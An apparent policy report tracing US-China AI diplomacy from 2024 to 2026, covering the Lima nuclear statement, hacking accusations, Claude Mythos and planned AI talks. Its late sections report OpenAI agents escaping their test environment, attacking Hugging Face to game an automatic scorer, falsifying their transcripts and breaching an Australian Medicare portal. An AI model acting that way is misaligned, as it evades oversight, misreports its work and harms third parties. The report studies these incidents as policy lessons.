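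Evidence of real accidents could change minds in Beijing if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, China may have been holding out for something in return. The private talks slightly support Remler, because by 2020 Chinese experts had already agreed with American ones that machine learning systems often fail in unexpected ways. But they were discussing weapons, and the views of academics at Tsinghua may not have reached the diplomats in Geneva.

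### The view from China

A former international lawyer who had joined several expert discussions in China and abroad gave a different explanation of the Chinese position in Geopolitechs shortly after the meeting. The lawyer wrote that most Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI than with catastrophic risks. Some also thought that China was ahead of the United States in regulating AI. Chinese companies already had to watermark AI output, show that their training data was legal and put their models through safety evaluations. The US Congress had passed no comparable law, and the coming election left Biden's executive order on AI in doubt. The Chinese government and Chinese companies therefore had little confidence that Washington would regulate its own industry.

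It was natural for the Chinese delegates to bring up export controls, since the United States was asking for China's help in making AI safe while trying to keep the best chips for building it out of China's hands. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* was harsher, blaming Washington's "obsession" with AI as a field of competition.

The Geopolitechs commentary calls the meeting a dialogue for the sake of dialogue but still counts it as a success, because the two governments managed to discuss the subject calmly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua goes further, writing in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, that Geneva made AI a standing item in official dialogue. That is generous, because although Sullivan and Wang agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round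 "at an appropriate time" (Xinhua, 2024), the Biden administration never held one.

### Did the two sides send the wrong people?

Americans usually attribute the failure to mismatched delegations. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Singer describes the delegations the same way. If that was the problem, sending more engineers next time should be an easy fix.

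The official lists support this only in part. China's delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator as well as diplomats. Chhabra and Center, whom MacCarthy and Schonander count among the technical experts, held policy posts, and the American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. However, a list of agencies does not show who attended. A science ministry can send someone from its international office, and Singer may have spoken to people who were there. MacCarthy and Schonander are less reliable on this meeting, because they write that it focused on military uses of AI, which neither readout supports.

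China's choice of chairman is better evidence of a mismatch. It gave the job to the department that manages relations with the United States, although the Foreign Ministry has an arms control department that handles negotiations on global AI governance. The Geopolitechs commentary infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of the wider relationship, much like its climate talks with Washington, while the Americans wanted a professional exchange about safety risks.

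Ryan Hass, a former US official now at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and says the two sides expected different agendas and results. This explanation seems to fit the evidence best, because just before the meeting Washington had publicly ruled out negotiating on the subject Beijing most wanted to raise. Better-matched experts might have had a useful conversation about how to test AI models, but they would still have arrived with incompatible instructions. The two governments probably chose such different delegations because they had different aims for the meeting.

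### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments cooperated more easily in New York, where the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one in July. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. The American text promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese text is about helping developing countries build up their AI in a "non-discriminatory" environment, according to Project Syndicate. The word "non-discriminatory" can easily be read as a criticism of export controls.

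General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the gesture required little commitment, but it gave Biden and Xi something to cite when they met again.

### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, less than two weeks after Trump's election victory, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time during Biden's presidency. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

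The sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph on AI, and Sullivan told reporters that it was about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". The main Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, uses nearly the same words. The American readout adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The main Chinese readout omits this, but a spokesperson included it in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published the next day.

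Newspapers have often described the understanding as broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons. That term includes the computers and communications through which leaders receive warnings and send orders, but the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons.

The difference could matter in a crisis. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data and reports incoming missiles. Officers pass on the report, and a president with a few minutes to respond orders a launch. The order would be consistent with the Lima statement because a person made the decision, even though it rested on a machine's mistake. The statement also leaves both militaries free to use AI to choose nuclear targets or draw up a president's options.

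It also doesn't cover conventional forces, which are hard to separate from nuclear ones. Some missiles and bombers can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and some satellite links serve both forces, as Sun points out in a commentary published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. If an autonomous weapon hit one of these by mistake, the other side could take the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. In the same publication, Kahl suggests adding a pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

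The presidents did not define "human control" either. The American experts' glossary defines "meaningful human control" demandingly. People must make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to be sure that their action is lawful, and use a properly designed and tested weapon. A president acting on a false warning would probably fail the second condition. Sun warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person does little more than give formal approval.

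Some of these gaps are probably deliberate. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks the two countries should also consider the possible benefits. One example would be software that spots a false alarm sooner than a tired officer does. Sun proposes examining each step in deploying nuclear weapons and deciding to use them, identifying the risks and agreeing on limits for AI.

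### Why nobody can check it

The Lima statement has no provision for verification, and it is hard to see how it could have had one. Traditional arms control deals with the number and location of weapons, as Sullivan told reporters in Lima. Satellites can help count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program makes a decision inside a command post.

Kahl describes two obstacles to checking any agreement on military AI. The same software may run on both civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Inspectors would need access to the systems themselves, which could expose weaknesses or help the other side spy. This objection is especially strong for nuclear command systems, which are among the things a government most wants to hide. Even a successful inspection might prove little, because either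 side could change the software afterwards.

### Concession or announcement?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither president gave anything up in Lima, because each government would have kept people in charge of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, whatever the other decided. On this view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own, and Sullivan conceded that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

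China had been slow to make this commitment. The Washington Times (2024) reported that there had been rumours before Woodside of a deal to keep AI out of nuclear weapons, but no deal followed. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match the American declaration, and in early May 2024 one of its officials, Paul Dean, called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior", according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. China did not match it in Geneva. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a document from a summit in Seoul that ruled out the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle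 by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

China did make a concession, though apparently only a verbal one. WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before, and there is no public evidence that either country changed a weapon, a procedure or a plan as a result. A public commitment by a head of state still has some value, because a Chinese or American general who later proposed automating the launch decision would first have to explain why the president should go back on it.

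For Sullivan, the main benefit was that the two countries had agreed on anything at all. He told reporters in Lima that it was a long-term danger for two nuclear powers with advanced AI to be unable to reach an understanding on either subject, and that a basic principle was a place to start. When a reporter asked whether the Trump administration would stand by the agreement, he said it had given no assurances.

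## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the return to talks, 2025 to May 2026

After Trump won the election, Sullivan advised the incoming administration to continue the AI dialogue with China, but it let the dialogue lapse. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the new team was "far more laissez-faire" about AI and did not seem very interested.

Many American policymakers saw AI as a race that only one country could win. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described their reasoning in the Los Angeles Times as winner-takes-all, which meant the United States had to speed up. People who believe this will see talks about limits as a distraction at best, and at worst as help for the country that is behind. Even in May 2026, days before the Beijing summit, Mehta saw "almost no support" among policymakers for formal talks with China on governing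 AI.

The two governments negotiated over AI in 2025, mainly about American limits on chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the same month their governments agreed on a one-year truce over tariffs and rare earths. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that AI was listed at the meeting among the promising areas for cooperation. By the following spring, the governments had still held no official talks on AI risks.

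### Hacking accusations in both directions

Meanwhile, the two governments kept accusing each other of hacking. The most serious American charges concern two groups that security researchers named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and neither charge depends on AI.

Volt Typhoon broke into the networks of American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. It had caused no disruption by April 2025 but was positioning itself for possible hostile action, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). Salt Typhoon broke into American telecommunications companies and obtained US officials' text messages and phone calls, SC Media reported. Volt Typhoon worries American officials more than Salt Typhoon's ordinary espionage does, because a water utility has few secrets worth stealing and access to its network is mainly useful for sabotage.

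China denied the telecommunications charge in November 2024, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said it had no interest in interfering in other countries' affairs through cyberspace, according to Global Times' *China refutes US intelligence accusations of hacking* (2024). Chinese officials had usually blamed Volt Typhoon on a criminal group. But at a secret meeting in Geneva that December, they linked its intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

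Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, indicated that the Volt Typhoon hacks resulted from US military backing for Taiwan, but neither he nor the other Chinese officials said that China was responsible. Some headlines overstated the remarks as a confession, including SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. The American officials in the room took the remarks as confirmation, according to the Journal passage quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. If they understood Wang correctly, he was warning the US about Taiwan, and he could do so only in private and without admitting anything.

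In public, China accused the United States of the same behaviour. Lin called the United States the world's largest "empire of hackers" when it charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking in March 2025, according to Wang (2025), in *China rejects US hacking accusation, calls out hypocrisy*. Lin's ministry also pointed to two cases that Chinese cybersecurity bodies had disclosed the previous December, in which American intelligence agencies attacked Chinese technology companies.

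China made a more serious charge in October 2025, when its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. Communications, finance, power, transport and defence depend on the centre's signal, so the charge was roughly China's counterpart to the US accusation over Volt Typhoon. The ministry said the Americans had stolen data from staff members' phones in 2022 and used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks in 2023 and 2024. It said it had evidence but published none with the accusation. The US embassy did not address the charge and replied that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States, according to Fortune's *China says the U.S. used dozens of 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025).

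### An espionage campaign with AI doing most of the work

A month later, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an account of a hacking campaign that did depend on AI. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

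Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, and decided what to steal. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI had carried out largely without human intervention.

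The model also made mistakes that slowed the hackers, who had to check everything it reported. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery.

Companies had already reported state hackers using AI. In August 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese hackers had used its models against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. Microsoft had reported that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI much more to organise attacks on the United States, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The September campaign differed in how much of the work the hackers handed over to AI.

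Security experts disputed how much of the work was really automated. The percentage leaves out the work of building the system that directed Claude, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part and "human intensive". He also said the campaign was not fully automatic. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

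Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 per cent figure and thought existing automation could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, found the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them. Both spoke to Live Science for *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Klein's comparison with a team of ten is probably a better guide to the practical effect than the percentage. A government with a fixed number of skilled hackers could go after many more targets, even if it broke into only a few.

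Outsiders could check very little of this. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders use to recognise an intruder. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in.

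The evidence for blaming China was partly circumstantial. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that their targets matched the likely interests of the Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not share.

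Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Researchers later found other Chinese groups using American models too, which makes the hackers' choice less puzzling.

Lin said he was not familiar with the report but condemned "accusations made without evidence". Because Anthropic had withheld some of its evidence and all of the victims' names, the Chinese government could dismiss the accusation without answering it in detail.

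### Chinese hackers and open models

Anthropic could end the September campaign by closing the hackers' accounts, but this would not stop hackers who run an open model on their own computers, because they don't need an account.

The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026). The groups used open models at several stages of their attacks. They generally preferred models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are fairly capable, cheap to run and easy to customise, and have few safeguards against hacking. TeamT5 had not yet seen any of the groups use Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for them.

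The doubling is hard to interpret because the published account does not give the number of attacks or the periods that TeamT5 compared. TeamT5 is based in Taiwan and mostly sees attacks on Taiwan and its neighbours, and the groups might have become busier for reasons other than AI. The evidence that the groups use AI is stronger, because TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from their operations. In one case, hackers used Claude Code inside the network of a Taiwanese technology company.

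Another Taiwanese firm, CyCraft, found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $44,500 to $74,000). The start-up had used OpenAI's ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. At least four hacking groups bought its software, and the activity of one overlapped with that of a group the US Justice Department says is backed by the Chinese government. This makes it hard to say whether the start-up counts as a non-state actor.

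### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic had built it as a general-purpose model, but it turned out to be better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser and other important software.

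One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. It needed far less help than the unreliable model that hackers had to guide through the September campaign.

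Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the developers to fix or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that could repair important software before others had similar tools. The first partners were Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and six other organisations. More than 40 others also received access. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

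MacCarthy and Schonander point out that none of the participants was Chinese. Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing US national security, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it argued that the new hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Giving the model to China would have contradicted both positions.

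At a private meeting in Singapore in April, organised by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to give China access to the company's most advanced AI model, and they refused. The request was not official, but American officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved it, and staff at the US National Security Council were alarmed. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the exchange. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report, describes the episode.

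Chinese officials argued that they needed such models to find weak points in their own critical infrastructure. The argument has some merit, because nobody with access to Mythos is likely to check software that only Chinese power companies or hospitals use, although Chinese users can install the fixes when the maintainers of Linux or a web browser repair flaws that Mythos found. However, China could also have used the model to find flaws in American software, and Anthropic could not have given it one ability without the other.

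In June the US government imposed its own limits, ordering Anthropic to restrict foreign access to newer versions of the model. By mid-July it had lifted the order for Fable 5, a version with safeguards against hacking, but only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

### Alarm in Washington and Beijing

Mythos weakened the case for treating AI purely as a race. The United States was ahead, since an American company had built the model, but American banks, hospitals and government databases were still exposed. A criminal gang with a stolen copy, or with a similar model a year later, could threaten them whichever country was leading. Sullivan said the administration had lacked interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". The Los Angeles Times reported that shared alarm over Mythos had led the two governments to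 quietly discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel.

One of Beijing's two worries was falling behind. American officials had for years put the US lead at about six months, but some now thought that Mythos and OpenAI's latest model had stretched it to between nine months and a year, according to La Nación. Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The Fudan researchers, by contrast, cite March 2026 data that put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. Their figure predates the Mythos announcement and draws partly on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, so it is a poor guide to which country has the better hacking tools.

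Beijing also worried that the United States would use the model against China. By August 2026, Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Former American officials told The New York Times that the US government did hope its intelligence agencies could use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks.

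MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for the talks. The timing supports their view, since the first reports of a possible dialogue appeared a month later, and Sullivan, a well-placed former official, saw the same change. But Trump's visit to China had been planned for months and postponed several times, and the two leaders had already named AI in Busan as a subject for cooperation. The Trump administration probably wanted to talk about AI risks because of Mythos, and the visit allowed it to do so in May.

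### Preparing for the summit

On 6 May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks. People familiar with the discussions named three possible subjects: AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using powerful open models. Bessent was leading for the United States, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had joined discussions on setting up the talks, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. Beijing had not yet named its lead official.

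The involvement of two finance ministries was a change from 2024, when diplomats and national security officials ran the talks. Citing Reuters, the Fudan researchers write that the trade negotiators were now coordinating on AI. They see the trade teams' frequent meetings and existing working relationship as a practical reason for this. They also expect it to shift the dialogue towards trade questions such as export controls.

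On 10 May a senior administration official told reporters that Washington wanted a "channel of communication" on AI like those it had with China on other sensitive subjects. The official said that the channel's form and how formal it would be were "yet to be determined", and that the leaders' meeting was a chance to "open up a conversation". Digital Watch attributed the idea of an AI hotline between senior leaders to analysts. The Chinese embassy said that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks, but the Foreign Ministry in Beijing said only that the two sides were in contact about the visit.

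Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was leading in AI, according to The Standard's *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*.

### What the Beijing summit produced

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He did not explain whether he meant a formal agreement or simply a procedure, and neither government has published such a text from the summit.

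Trump was less definite when asked on Fox News whether the two countries had agreed on any AI guardrails. "We talked about it," he replied. He said he wanted some but that they were hard to put on "when we are competing with each other", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the official American list of results, does not mention AI. It lists a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment, an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, when a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May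 19, 2026* (2026). He did not mention a protocol, a channel or non-state actors.

| Subject | Public statements | Status after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue between the two governments on AI | Guo said the leaders had agreed to launch it; Bessent said talks would start | Agreed, but missing from The White House's list of results |
| A protocol on keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent said the two sides would set one up | Announced by the United States only |
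| A channel of communication on AI | A senior US official proposed one before the summit | Discussed; neither government announced one |
| Guardrails on AI | Trump said the leaders had talked about them | Discussed |
| Autonomous military systems | People familiar with the preparations named them as a possible subject | No announced result |

The summit restored roughly what Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside two and a half years earlier, a promise to hold talks. It did not publicly settle anything about state hacking. During the summit, Elizabeth Vish argued in *Cyber Redlines and China* (2026) that the meeting should begin the removal of Volt Typhoon from American infrastructure, but neither the White House's list nor Guo's statement mentions the intrusions.

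Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors would demand more of China than of the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict their most powerful models to approved customers, but most leading Chinese companies release their models openly and cannot control who uses them after that. According to La Nación, people in the American industry were already trying to persuade China not to release its most powerful models openly, and Chinese officials remained sceptical.

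Sun, the Tsinghua scholar, expected a broader agenda than in 2024, perhaps including AI's effect on jobs for young people. He thought leaving disputes such as chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

Opinions in Washington crossed party lines. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan because the United States and China are the two main innovators in AI. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to dialogue but wanted to see the details. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, doubted that China could be trusted and thought talks would probably lead to the theft of American technology, Semafor reported.

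Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, which meant mid-July at the latest. By late July the two governments had set no date, place or agenda, though they expected to meet before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. China was still deciding which ministries should send officials. One source told Quartz (2026) that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones, which was what the Americans had hoped for in Geneva.

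## Runaway agents and the agreement of September 2026

On 21 July 2026, while Chinese officials were still working out which ministries should take part in the AI dialogue, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Bessent had said in May that the talks would be about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By 20 September he was proposing that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. A senior American official had already raised the idea of a channel before the Beijing summit, but the break-in, and an earlier one that Australia made public in September, gave officials real cases to think about.

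### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI reduced the usual safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, running as agents, got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack.

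The figures are approximate. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and left much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

The agents could already generate answers to the test, and METR concluded that they carried out the attack mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An outsider could hardly have guessed this, because hundreds of intruders working together over several days look like a well-organised hacking group, quite possibly one that works for a state.

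The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. METR found false passages, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI would need those records to explain an incident to the American government, which would then have to explain it to Beijing.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

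Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 17 July. If American officials had then asked OpenAI, it would probably have said that it was checking whether it was a victim. The officials could have told Beijing in good faith that they knew of no American involvement, and would have had to retract that a few days later.

There would have been no warning to send over an incident channel that week. But a question from Beijing might have prompted OpenAI to check its agents sooner. The company has conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. China also had a direct interest in the victim, Hugging Face, because Chinese developers publish many of their open models there.

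### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then got public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November.

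The damage was small. The portal holds aggregate figures on health care use, and Defence Minister Richard Marles said it contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. However, Jose and Thomas (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

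The news took three months to reach the prime minister's office. There were three separate delays.

1. For up to 54 days, nobody knew. The Australian government's systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of earlier agent runs.
2. For at least 29 more days, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.
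3. For another nine days, the news moved slowly through the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox that takes security tips from the public, at 2.42 in the morning on 10 September. Staff saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Only on the ninth day did the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear about it.

A direct line between governments would not have helped with the first delay. It could have shortened the second only if OpenAI had told the American government earlier. The third happened inside the receiving government, which had every reason to want the warning, so it matters who staffs each end of a line and whom they must wake up.

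Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. The government set up a taskforce to investigate, among other things, whether a crime had taken place, and Albanese warned that the agent might have affected three other government health websites. Information Age reports that Australian officials had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

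Much of this anger was about the late notice, since little valuable data was lost. The most useful lesson for diplomats was probably that a government told late about a minor accident may reasonably wonder what else it has not been told.

Australia announced the breach on 24 September, four days after Bessent made his proposal, so the breach probably did not inspire it. But the news came during Xi's visit to Washington, on the same day that leading AI companies appealed to governments at the UN Security Council to work together on managing AI. Reuters had already reported on 4 September an earlier cross-border incident, in which OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents.

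### What each side wanted to discuss

Planning for the talks began before any of this was widely known. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September. Analysts expected Beijing to prioritize Claude Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open models (Chen, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*). Triolo thought a first meeting might settle a few basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

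The Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models, partly because of concern about what Mythos could do. These limits would have partly met Bessent's aim of keeping such models from non-state actors.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage in AI, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before that conference.

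By early September, more of the American agenda was known from another Reuters report, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), which cited a single source who had heard about the planning. According to the source, Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It was also worried that a future Chinese model would match Mythos at hacking, and it wanted to complain that Chinese companies were training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

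### Asking the laboratories to police themselves

The same source described another American idea, which was to ask AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could help prevent AI-linked attacks. This was attractive because companies know far more than governments about what their models are doing, and security firms already routinely share threat information. The idea also needed no new law, which suited the US administration. That same week it was urging the G20 countries to avoid writing rules for AI. China signed the resulting document, the Carolina Principles, which discourages regulation aimed specifically at AI.

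But the two OpenAI incidents are evidence against relying on companies to police themselves. When Reuters published the proposal on 4 September, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks and had not told Australia. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. An agreement to share information does little good if the company doesn't have it or takes a month to check it.

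The proposal also did not address what seems to have been a real Chinese concern. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Trump had signed an order in June setting up voluntary security reviews of such models before their release, but the government had not published the criteria. The proposal asked the same companies to police themselves, which was unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

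In practice, companies in each country would also have been reluctant to send threat information to companies in the other, because useful information often describes an unfixed weakness. Anthropic would not even sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and Washington was accusing Chinese laboratories of theft.

### Craig Mundie and the private channels

Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who helps lead the private AI dialogue between the two countries, had become an important go-between. According to Chen, he was sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. His Microsoft connection may have helped, since Reuters had reported in August that the company had one of the deepest relationships with Beijing of any foreign technology company.

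Governments often test ideas in private meetings before negotiating officially. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, described an example in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used private meetings to suggest what renewed talks might cover and how senior the participants should be. They then took the results back to official channels and negotiated there.

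The arrangement lets each government find out what the other would refuse without making it refuse in public. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in private talks on military AI, told KPBS that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons "was only possible" because of years of such discussions. His claim is plausible, because Chinese and American experts had agreed on much the same principle before their presidents did, though as a participant he is not a neutral judge of the talks' value.

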